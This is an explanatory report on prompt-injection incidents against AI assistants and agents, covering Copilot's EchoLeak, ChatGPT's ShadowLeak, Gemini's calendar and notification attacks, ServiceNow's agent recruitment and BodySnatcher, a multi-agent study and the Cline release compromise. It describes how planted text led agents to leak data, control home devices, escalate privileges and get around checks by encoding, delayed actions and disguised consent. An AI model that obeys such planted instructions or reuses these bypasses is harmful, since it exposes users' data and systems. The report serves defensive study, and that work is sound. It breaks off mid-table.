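Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, which counts as high. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists both assessments, and they agree on most points: an attacker could strike over the internet, without an account or any action by the user, and could do serious harm to confidentiality. (Scoring it as needing no user action is slightly generous to the attacker, who had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot something.)

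The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the harm extended beyond the component containing the flaw, and that the attacker could tamper with data to a limited degree. The US database accepted neither judgement. The first disagreement depends partly on whether the mailbox and files are separate systems that Copilot exposed, which supports Microsoft's higher score, or whether Copilot and everything it is allowed to read are one system, which supports the lower score.

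Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. He said five months was very long for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

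No one has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none either. CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. In their statements, neither company explained how Microsoft had checked, which matters because the attack was designed so that victims wouldn't notice it.

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of embedded images and the links that had escaped its filter. Microsoft has kept adding filters. In July 2026 it announced that its email security service would detect messages containing prompt injections and automatically quarantine those it was most confident about (Microsoft, 2026). This detection makes crude attacks harder, but it faces the same difficulty as the classifier that EchoLeak evaded. Microsoft advises developers to assume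 that injection will happen and to design systems to contain it.

Containment failed again within a year. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined a prompt injection with two conventional web vulnerabilities. One click by the victim could expose emails, files and login codes. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 6.5, which reflects the need for that click, and reports that Microsoft had fully mitigated it and knew of no exploitation.

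### ShadowLeak and data that left from the provider's servers

A similar attack on ChatGPT did not go through the employee's browser. It targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail and let it browse the web, which gives it all three parts of the trifecta.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the security company planted instructions in an email and then asked Deep Research to study that day's messages about a new employee. The agent found a name and address in another email, added them to a URL and opened it. The user approved nothing and saw no sign of the leak.

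Safety training and other restrictions stopped Radware's early attempts. The agent refused direct instructions to send out personal data. When the researchers disguised the instructions, it still treated the address as suspicious and searched for information about it instead of opening it. They found it fairly easy to persuade the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get the web request sent. In the final version, the model encoded the personal data first, so the software handling the request received only a harmless-looking string. This check had the same flaw as the filters EchoLeak bypassed, because it relied on the data being in a recognizable form.

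Radware reports that this version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI reports a 50% success rate for the email about staff changes described earlier, tested with the same user request. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware wrote several and sent OpenAI an improved one the day after its first report. Either rate would be high enough for a real attacker, who can send many emails.

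The main difference from EchoLeak was where the data left from. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so a stricter browser rule could have stopped it. A company monitoring its network also had some chance of noticing the request, though probably a small one, because it went to a Microsoft domain that office computers contact all day. Deep Research opened the attacker's page from OpenAI's servers. The request never passed through the company's network or computers, so the company's monitoring tools could not detect or block it.

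ChatGPT already restricted the addresses from which it would display images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research could open, so stolen data could be sent to any address. Radware expects the same method to work through other connected services, such as shared documents and calendar invitations, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

Companies can clean incoming email before an agent reads it, for example by removing hidden text. Radware, which sells protection for agents, considers this much less effective than continuously checking whether an agent's actions match what the user asked for. A customer could make such checks only with access to the agent's actions. In this case those took place inside OpenAI's systems, so much of the responsibility falls on the provider.

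Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged the flaw on 3 September. OpenAI has since described safeguards meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL of a page it fetches. They do not aim to detect every injection or guarantee that the page itself is free of harmful instructions.

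## Google's Gemini assistants and actions delayed until the user spoke

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak stole data, but planted text can also have physical effects. In August 2025, three researchers used it to make Google's Gemini open the windows of a flat and switch on its boiler. Google already had a check meant to stop text in an email or document from triggering sensitive actions, but the researchers got around it by making the actions wait for the user's next ordinary message.

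In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needed only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address. In most tests, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, and the victim then asked the assistant about upcoming events. The researchers also put instructions in email subject lines. Their summary table lists shared documents as a third route, but they describe individual tests only with invitations and emails. They ran every test on their own accounts.

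They sorted the threats into five classes and rated the risk of 14 outcomes, first for the assistants as they were and then with the proposed defences added.

| Class of threat | What the planted text does | Outcomes (risk before → after the proposed defences) |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes the assistant's answers in one conversation | Phishing (very high → medium); abusive messages (high → low); spam (medium → very low) |
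| Long-term memory poisoning | Plants information that the assistant keeps for later conversations | Disinformation (low → very low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the same function that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium → very low) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different function of the assistant | Opening windows (critical → medium); switching on the boiler or lights (high → low) |
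| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on the phone | Streaming video of the user, stealing emails, spreading a worm (critical → medium); stealing meeting details (very high → medium); locating the user (high → low); downloading a file (medium → very low) |

The paper describes direct tests of 11 of these outcomes. For disinformation, it relies on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger, who also found the GitHub Copilot flaw. It infers from the spam test, in which Gemini displayed a link the attacker chose, that phishing would also work. It extrapolates from the theft of emails to the worm, which would spread by emailing the victim's contacts.

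### Why the delay mattered

In Gemini's assistants, a central model called the orchestrator plans how to meet a request and passes tasks to agents that each handle one service, such as the calendar or home devices. Google allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent, so a calendar agent that read a hostile invitation could not call the home agent. Each agent also shared only its output, not everything it read. But the calendar agent's output included the invitation's title, so instructions planted in the title reached the orchestrator, which could start the home agent.

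Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how Rehberger found in November 2023 that Gemini, then called Bard, would not open a user's emails or documents in the same turn that it read untrusted content. (A turn is one message from the user and the assistant's response.) It would still use less sensitive tools, such as flight and hotel searches. The protection ended with the turn, but the untrusted text stayed in the conversation. Rehberger therefore planted instructions for Gemini to act when a later condition was met, and when the user sent another message, Gemini opened a private document.

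The 2025 attacks followed the same pattern. The assistant listed the user's events, the user thanked it, and the assistant treated the thanks as a request for the planted action and carried it out. By then it had finished reading the calendar and the newest message came from the user, so a check limited to the current turn had nothing to block.

Rehberger recommends requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive action once untrusted text has entered a conversation. This would close the gap but make the assistant less convenient to use. An assistant that regularly reads email and calendars would almost always have untrusted text in the conversation, so it would ask for confirmation often. Users may respond by switching off all confirmations, as many VS Code users have done.

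Google had known about the technique for more than a year when the three researchers used it. Rehberger at first thought its impact was limited, because Google had closed a route for sending out stolen data and Gemini's tools mostly retrieved information. He warned that it would become much more serious if Gemini gained tools that could change things. By 2025 Gemini could delete calendar events, control home devices and open apps.

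### From the calendar to the home and the phone

WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the home demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat, where the lights went out, the window shutters rolled up and the boiler came on. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

Nassi and colleagues call this privilege escalation, because the attacker gained abilities that the first agent lacked. It fits the traditional meaning of the term if one treats the calendar agent as a separate system, since that agent had no access to the windows. But the assistant as a whole already had access with the user's permission, so if one treats it as a single system, it was a confused deputy.

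The attacker could go beyond the assistant's own tools by making it open other apps. On Android, Gemini has an agent for phone functions that can open web addresses and links to apps. In one test, the agent opened Zoom and joined the attacker's meeting, which streamed video of the user. Gemini did not need camera access because Zoom had it.

The same agent could open the phone's browser at a URL the attacker controlled. The request revealed the phone's rough location through its IP address, and the page could start a download. The URL could also carry stolen data, as in EchoLeak, and in one test it contained the titles of six meetings. These attacks worked only on Android, because they relied on Android allowing the assistant to start other apps.

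Brodt and colleagues, whose survey of 36 incidents includes this study, call both kinds of spread lateral movement, meaning an attacker's progress from the first compromised system to others. Limiting what the calendar agent could do would not have contained the attack, because the attacker's reach depended on every agent the orchestrator could start and everything the apps could do once open.

### How the researchers rated the risk

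The researchers adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each outcome's impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four ratings. For likelihood, they averaged six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. They then combined impact and likelihood in a matrix to get a risk level.

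By the paper's definitions, a typical attack scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for how little the user has to do. The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is to attempt and doesn't depend on how many people are trying. The paper does not report how often the attacks worked.

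Ten of the 14 outcomes (71%) were rated high risk or worse, although the paper gives 73%. Some of the ratings are debatable. Opening the windows is rated critical because someone could then photograph the occupant. The same method would rate it very high rather than critical if it considered only safety, where the concern is burglary.

The ratings after the proposed defences are weaker evidence, since they come from assumptions and do not test anything Google deployed. The proposal combines several measures:

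- keeping each agent's context separate and preventing chains of actions
- screening inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text
- asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside text

The researchers assumed that an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, months of work and inside knowledge of the defences to get past them. These assumptions lower the average score to 7/6 (about 1.17), just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point for expertise would make the attacks "moderately likely" and raise the theft of emails from a medium risk to a high one.

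### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes. On 13 June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five layers of defence. Google uses classifiers to look for planted instructions and adds reminders for the model to keep to the user's task. Other software removes outside images and suspicious links. Gemini asks for confirmation before some risky actions and notifies users when a defence stops something. Nassi and colleagues note that these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place during their tests.

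In a statement printed in the paper, Google reported that it had extended user confirmation to potentially risky actions involving the user's Workspace data, other apps or devices. This is the most direct answer to the delayed attacks, because a thank-you from the user should no longer be enough to open a window. Google also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations and found its defences robust, but it gave no figures.

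In the statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with recorded demonstrations on its live products. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, raised a better objection when he told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a user's calendar. The paper acknowledges that the attack depends on this setting but treats the default as favourable to the attacker.

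The researchers replied that some of their attacks used emails or document titles instead. That is a good answer for the video call and the theft of emails, which the paper describes working from an email's subject line. It is less convincing for the home devices, because the paper tested those attacks only with invitations. Stricter settings might still let in an invitation from someone the victim knows, such as a colleague or spouse, and the researchers consider such people plausible attackers.

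Wen also told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

### Consent to a question the user did not notice

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon got past the new defences. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published by SafeBreach, the security company where he works, describes attacks through phone notifications, which Gemini can read aloud on Android. Anyone who could message the victim on WhatsApp, Slack or SMS could supply the planted text.

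The original form of delayed action now failed in every attempt. By trial and error, Yair found that Gemini would still open the window if it first asked the user whether to do so and the user said yes. He inferred from this behaviour that the new check compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous output to determine whether the reply made sense as consent. This inference led him to an attack that worked.

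As Yair understood it, the check could not tell whether the user had heard and understood the question. He got Gemini to include a question about the window, in a form the user would not understand or hear, alongside an ordinary question. When the user said yes to the ordinary question, Gemini opened the window. This attack works well on voice assistants because they often ask for a reply, and a user who is driving may never look at the screen.

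The request for consent was a weak safeguard because it was part of the model's output, which the planted text could control. A separate confirmation box, with wording set by software outside the model, would be much harder to disguise this way.

The technique made almost all of the earlier outcomes possible again, including control of home devices and video streaming through Zoom. By then Google had begun checking web addresses before Gemini opened them, but Gemini would follow a redirect from an approved address to the Zoom app without asking the user. EchoLeak had exploited a similar gap. Yair simulated the redirect on his test phone rather than altering a public website.

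Yair also found two new kinds of harm. An attacker could make Gemini attribute a fake message to one of the victim's real contacts, even without knowing the contact's name. The attacker could also make lasting changes, which the team had failed to do in the earlier study. Yair got Gemini to remember a false name for the user and to schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, so a notification on a phone could affect conversations on a tablet or smart speaker.

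Rehberger had already planted false memories through a document, and the 2025 study relied on that demonstration. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Google rated the problem low in both likelihood and impact, while Rehberger argued that the effect on an individual could still be significant. The study also rated memory poisoning low, but it considered only disinformation. A recurring task that reads private messages is a more serious threat.

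SafeBreach reported the new attacks on 17 August 2025, the same month the researchers presented the first study. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Yair's account mentions no special equipment or inside knowledge. This casts doubt on the study's estimate of what attackers would need to beat a full set of defences, although Google's defences were not exactly the set it proposed.

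A University of Hong Kong security alert, *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, describes another Gemini flaw involving calendar invitations. An invitation could expose private meeting data and lead to the creation of deceptive events.

Google now says that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). It now manages its rules on confirmation, web addresses and chains of tool calls through a central policy engine, so staff can respond to a new attack without waiting to retrain a model.

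## ServiceNow and agents that could call on more powerful agents

Google allowed only Gemini's orchestrator to start another agent. In Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, a standard feature let agents call on one another. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that text planted in a support ticket could make an agent that only sorted tickets call on one that changed records.

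ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle internal requests, such as password resets and equipment orders. The attacker in AppOmni's scenario needed only an account that could file a ticket.

### A ticket that recruited a second agent

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and categorized support tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update many kinds of records.

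According to AppOmni, Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and called on the Record Management agent. The contents of a ticket the attacker had no right to open ended up in the attacker's own ticket.

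The attacker only needed the agents to write the stolen data somewhere in ServiceNow that the attacker could read. The filters on links and images that EchoLeak evaded would not have stopped this, because the data never had to leave ServiceNow.

This was a confused deputy attack, because the agents misused rights they already had. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, which is traditional privilege escalation. Where the system could send email, he could also send record contents to an outside address.

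ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout. According to ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance*, the company's monitoring tool, Now Assist Guardian, uses a small language model to look for prompt injection and offensive content, so detection depends on that model recognising the attack. AppOmni doesn't report how often the protection worked or how many attempts the attack took.

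### Shared teams and borrowed rights

One Now Assist agent could call on another if the underlying language model supported the feature, both agents belonged to the same team, and the second agent was discoverable. All three conditions were met by default. Both language models that customers could choose supported the feature. Publishing agents to the same chat channel put them in one team, often without anyone realising, and made them discoverable. When an agent needed help, a component called the Orchestrator searched the team for the most suitable agent. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents this as a benefit, since agents that run into difficulty can get help.

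The agents also acted with the rights of whoever started the task. Here that was the administrator, so both agents had administrator rights. ServiceNow's software did not take into account the rights of the person who wrote the ticket, who had very few.

The two agents therefore had the same rights but different tools. The first agent seemed harmless because it could only read and sort tickets, but it could pass work to an agent with more tools. In effect, every agent on a team had the whole team's tools, so someone who reviewed the first agent alone would have missed the danger.

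Running an agent with its user's rights is often sensible, because the agent can't do anything the user couldn't do by hand. It becomes risky when the agent of a user with broad access reads text from someone with fewer rights. This happens routinely on a support desk, where staff with broad access handle requests from everyone else.

### Whether the defaults were a flaw

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of default settings. The dispute was over whether customers should have to change those settings to be safe.

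In ServiceNow's defense, customers controlled every setting involved. AppOmni acknowledges that the attack works only if the agents' tools run without supervision. In supervised mode, a user has to approve each action, and a setting that overrides this mode was off by default. AppOmni doesn't say whether the tools in its ticket test ran unsupervised by default, so the default settings alone may not have allowed the attack.

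AppOmni replied that administrators can't correct settings they don't know about. It advised customers to supervise any tool that can change records or send email, and to split agents into separate teams so that harmless ones can't reach powerful ones. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, but customers can do both without it. Supervision might have worked well here, because an administrator who had asked an agent to sort a ticket would have reason to question a request to copy another ticket into it. Separate teams are more reliable because they don't depend on someone noticing a suspicious request.

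Automatically grouping agents into teams is hard to justify because it gave them access to tools that their builders had not chosen for them. An administrator might never learn that they had this access.

ServiceNow has since reduced the rights that agents get from their users. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that a December 2025 release required "role masking" when setting up an agent that runs with its user's rights. A role is a bundle of permissions, and a masked agent gets only the user's roles that are on an approved list. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* says this limits the damage from "any prompt-driven error or misuse". Administrators can override the requirement, though ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* advises against it.

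The masks apply in sequence, first to a workflow, then to its agents and then to some of their tools, so each step can only remove roles. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes an exception. An agent can run under a fixed account of its own, with all of that account's roles, possibly including some that the user lacks. Such an agent would be valuable for an attacker to recruit.

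Role masking could have prevented Costello's agents from handing out the administrator role if the approved list left out the roles needed to do so. It might not have prevented the copying, because an agent that manages tickets needs a role that can read them. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, agents still run by default as the person who starts the task. New installations deny everyone access to an agent until an administrator grants it, but existing customers have to opt in. Denying access by default would not have helped in AppOmni's test, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents.

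The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, classifies AppOmni's finding as research rather than an incident. The index found no third-party security testing of ServiceNow's agents.

### An impersonated administrator

In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed another way to misuse the Record Management agent, an attack it named BodySnatcher. The attacker pretended to be an administrator and asked the agent directly, rather than planting text for an agent to find.

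ServiceNow lets outside programs such as Slack pass messages to its chatbot. The new connections it added for outside AI agents all used the same secret, for every customer. AppOmni found that anyone with this secret could supply a user's email address, and ServiceNow would treat them as that user without asking for a password or a second form of identification. The attacker could then start any active agent the user was allowed to run, even one the customer had never made available in a chat channel.

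In the demonstration, Costello had the Record Management agent, which came with the product, create a new account and give that account the administrator role. The agent's tool was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each step. These requests went to an address that the attacker couldn't read, but the attacker could guess that they were coming and send approvals anyway.

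Supervision failed because the person approving the action was the attacker. Separate teams would not have helped against BodySnatcher either, because the attacker went straight to the powerful agent. Willing (2026) writes in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, "None of this required clever prompt injection." Even a model that recognised every planted instruction would not have helped, because the agent was doing what its apparent user had asked.

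AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, which is debatable, since the main failure was in ordinary identity checks. But the agent made the attack much more serious. According to Costello, impersonation alone carried relatively little risk. At best, the attacker could have sent support staff a message in an administrator's name and hoped that someone acted on it. With the agent, the attacker could become an administrator without deceiving anyone.

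The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), describes it more cautiously, as letting someone without an account impersonate a user and do what that user is allowed to do. It still rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and it classes the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the agent better than it fits the faulty identity check.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the Record Management agent. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. Such attacks could be hard to spot afterwards. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user, so an investigator would have to look for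 other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address.

The removed agent was also the one that had carried out the ticket attack. Customers can still build equally powerful agents, and AppOmni advises them to review new agents before use and switch off any they no longer need.

### How injection passes between agents

The ticket attack relied on one agent accepting work from another, and systems with several agents often depend on this kind of trust. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that agents may accept instructions or summaries from each other without checking whether the sender had the authority to give them.

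The attacker doesn't need to break into the connection between the agents, because a compromised agent can pass on the attack through its normal messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) draws this conclusion from three studies. In one, a single altered image given to one agent led to the jailbreaking of more than a million others.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often such attacks worked in a test system of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator divided up the work and combined the results. The other agents retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analysed data, checked compliance with regulations and produced the output. Each agent had instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

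The researchers tested 14 attack routes, each with 50 different pieces of planted text. An attack succeeded if it made the target agent do something outside its permitted role.

| Where the attack acts | Routes and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Overriding the instructions (22%); imitating system text (18%); redefining the task (16%) | 19% |
| Results and descriptions of tools | Retrieved documents (48%); replies from outside services (44%); tool descriptions (42%); unexpected fields in results (38%) | 43% |
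| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's answer (36%); imitating system messages (34%); long messages that crowd out the receiver's instructions (28%); requests to agents outside the usual chain (26%) | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination, causing a cascade | Sending work to the wrong agent (32%); corrupting the combined result (28%); keeping a compromised job running (24%) | 28% |

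Cascades (28%) were slightly less common than attacks between agents (31%), but the difference is too small to mean much with so few attempts. Paul and Nandy consider cascades the most damaging because one hijacked agent can compromise the whole system's work. The gap between 19% for the user's messages and 43% for tools is much larger and probably real, at least in this system.

These percentages are a poor guide to the risk in other products. The researchers ran every attack on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported only the highest rate for each route. The 31% may therefore combine results from different models and be higher than the rate for any single model. But an attacker who kept adapting to the system might succeed more often than the fixed set of 50 texts did.

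It is also unclear whether the 31% covers a whole attack or only its second half, after the first agent has been hijacked. If it covers only the second half, and the first half succeeds 43% of the time, a whole attack would succeed about 13% of the time.

Tests on a system this small can show that planted text can pass from one agent to another despite written instructions to refuse, and which routes were weakest in one design. The researchers tested only one size of system, so their results can't show how risk grows with the number of agents. They also didn't give the same work and tools to a single agent, so it's unclear whether dividing the work made the system less safe.

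Paul and Nandy added four defences, which together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their figures for the separate categories suggest a final rate of about 3.2%. Signing every message and recording its origin reduced the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising, because a signature shows which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent can sign its messages like any other. Paul and Nandy also credit signing with preventing only three of the four routes. If the success rate of the fourth, long messages, had not changed, the average would still have been at least 7%.

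When software outside the models restricted each agent to the tools for its role, no attack in the tests got an agent to use any other tool. However, the success rate for attacks between agents stayed at 31%, so a hijacked agent could still mislead other agents and misuse the tools it had.

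## Cline and the bug-sorting agent that exposed its release credentials

The attacks on Copilot, Gemini and ServiceNow were demonstrations by researchers, but in February 2026 someone used a compromised token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. The theft of the token probably began with a prompt injection. Most people use Cline as a code editor extension, but the unauthorised release affected only the command-line version, which the company distributes through npm, a public registry of software packages.

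Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to 21 December 2025, when the company added an automated job, or workflow, to its code repository on GitHub. Whenever someone filed a bug report there, the workflow started Anthropic's Claude to analyse it and write a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the temporary machine that hosted the job.

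Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow copied the title of each report straight into Claude's prompt, so an outsider could write a title that Claude would take as part of its task. Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt. He doesn't say how many attempts he made.

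### How stored build files connected two jobs

Cline had given the workflow permission to read its GitHub repository and write to bug reports, but not to change the source code. According to Khan, the only secret directly exposed to the workflow was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. The tokens for publishing software belonged to other jobs, which released test versions every night. A reviewer could reasonably have concluded from these permissions that a hijacked agent might post silly replies or run up a bill, but could not publish software.

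However, the bug-sorting job and the nightly jobs shared a cache, which stores files so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. Cline depends on many packages written by other people, and the nightly job took its copies of them from the cache. Some of this code runs while the job prepares a release, so anyone who could change the cached files could affect what ran in a job that held the publishing tokens.

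GitHub gave every workflow on a repository's main branch access to the same cache, even if the workflow never used it. In a 2026 proposal to change the system, GitHub explained that this access did not depend on the permissions a maintainer had set. A trusted job could use files "it never produced and never reviewed". Cline's permission limits worked as intended but didn't apply to the cache.

In the ServiceNow attack, a weak agent had to persuade a stronger one to help. Here, no persuasion was necessary because the nightly job contained no language model and used the files it found. This route led to privilege escalation in the traditional sense, since neither the attacker nor the agent had the publishing tokens at the start.

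The tokens for nightly releases gave the same access as those for ordinary releases. Khan found that the two stores for Cline's editor extension tied each token to the publisher, so a token for the nightly extension could also update the main one. npm tied the token to a package, and Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. The job for ordinary releases didn't use the cache, but this gave little protection because the less protected nightly job held equivalent tokens.

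### The ignored report and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up with a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

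The company also began replacing its publishing tokens. It replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear there, so the page showed no active tokens.

Cline soon had another chance to notice the mistake. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones no longer worked. It had also audited its past releases and found none that were unauthorised. The audit couldn't show whether a stolen token still worked, because a thief who hadn't yet published anything would leave no trace in the list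 of releases.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) lists as warning signs that the release came from an ordinary user account instead of Cline's usual automated process, and that it lacked the signed record that shows where and how a package was built. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorised one seven minutes later, about eight hours after its release.

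### What the release did

Version 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Cline compared the release with the previous version and found that the program was identical. Only the file describing the package had changed, with a new version number and an added step to install OpenClaw. Cline concluded that the release delivered no malicious code and that nobody had accessed users' data.

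Security databases label the package differently. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) includes a finding from Amazon's scanning service that it contained malicious code. Both descriptions are defensible. Cline's description refers to OpenClaw, a legitimate program, but a package that secretly installs any other program behaves like malware.

Security companies also disagreed about how dangerous the attack was. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because its background service could give an attacker lasting access to a computer. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Plate (2026) considers the impact low because the release did not start that service, and thinks the attack had "more the character of a prank". Plate's assessment fits this release better. Likhith also cites a severe flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected older versions and the release installed the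 latest one.

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reproduces a headline that treats these as 4,000 computers, but one person or automated system can download a package several times. Plate reports 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending on 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so the count for the unauthorised version looks like Cline's normal traffic. Some of these downloads did lead to installations. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

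Cline's official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. That is reasonable for what the release did, but it doesn't reflect that the same person could have used the token to publish a version that stole passwords from everyone who installed it. With the extension tokens, an attacker could have reached far more people, because many editors update extensions automatically. Cline later audited every release between 21 December and 17 February, including its extensions, and found no other unauthorised version.

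### Who took the token, and when

It is well established that an outsider published the release with a token that Cline had meant to revoke. There is also good evidence that someone attacked the bug-sorting workflow in January. Security researcher Michael Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted bug report with instructions planted in its title. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) dates the report to 28 January (the evening of 27 January in the US). The account that filed it, whose name resembled that of GitHub's own automation service, closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

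There is strong but indirect evidence that this attack led to the theft of the token. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks, and he concluded that someone had apparently tampered with the stored files. He thought the bug-sorting workflow was the most obvious way in but wasn't certain. The anonymous email of 10 February also fits this explanation. But Bargury couldn't recover the program that the planted instructions were meant to run, and none of the published evidence shows the token being copied.

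The credential theft probably happened later than 10:51 p.m. Eastern time on 27 January, the time Bargury gives, which is when the attacker filed the report. If the attacker used the cache, they couldn't have obtained the token until a nightly job ran with the altered files, and the first suspicious failure came three days after the report. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a date that is too late, saying that an actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. By then Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow, so the publisher must have used a token that someone had taken earlier.

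The attacker's identity is unknown. Bargury attributes both the planted report and the release to the same account with high confidence, and thinks its owner was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for rewards. This is plausible because the account had also targeted a test repository that the software company New Relic had opened to such researchers, and the release did little damage. But bounty hunters don't normally install software on strangers' computers, and the person who took the token could have passed it to someone else. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* more cautiously describes the theft through the workflow as having "reportedly" happened.

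Khan's public disclosure could not have prompted the planted report, which came 12 days earlier, though his testing may have. He had avoided experimenting on Cline's own repository, but he tested on a public copy when a private one would have been safer, and the attacker's report closely resembled his tests. In a statement quoted in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said that a different actor had found his test and used it to attack Cline.

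### What each fix removed

Cline changed several parts of the system, and each change removes a different condition that the attack needed.

| Change | Condition it removes | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
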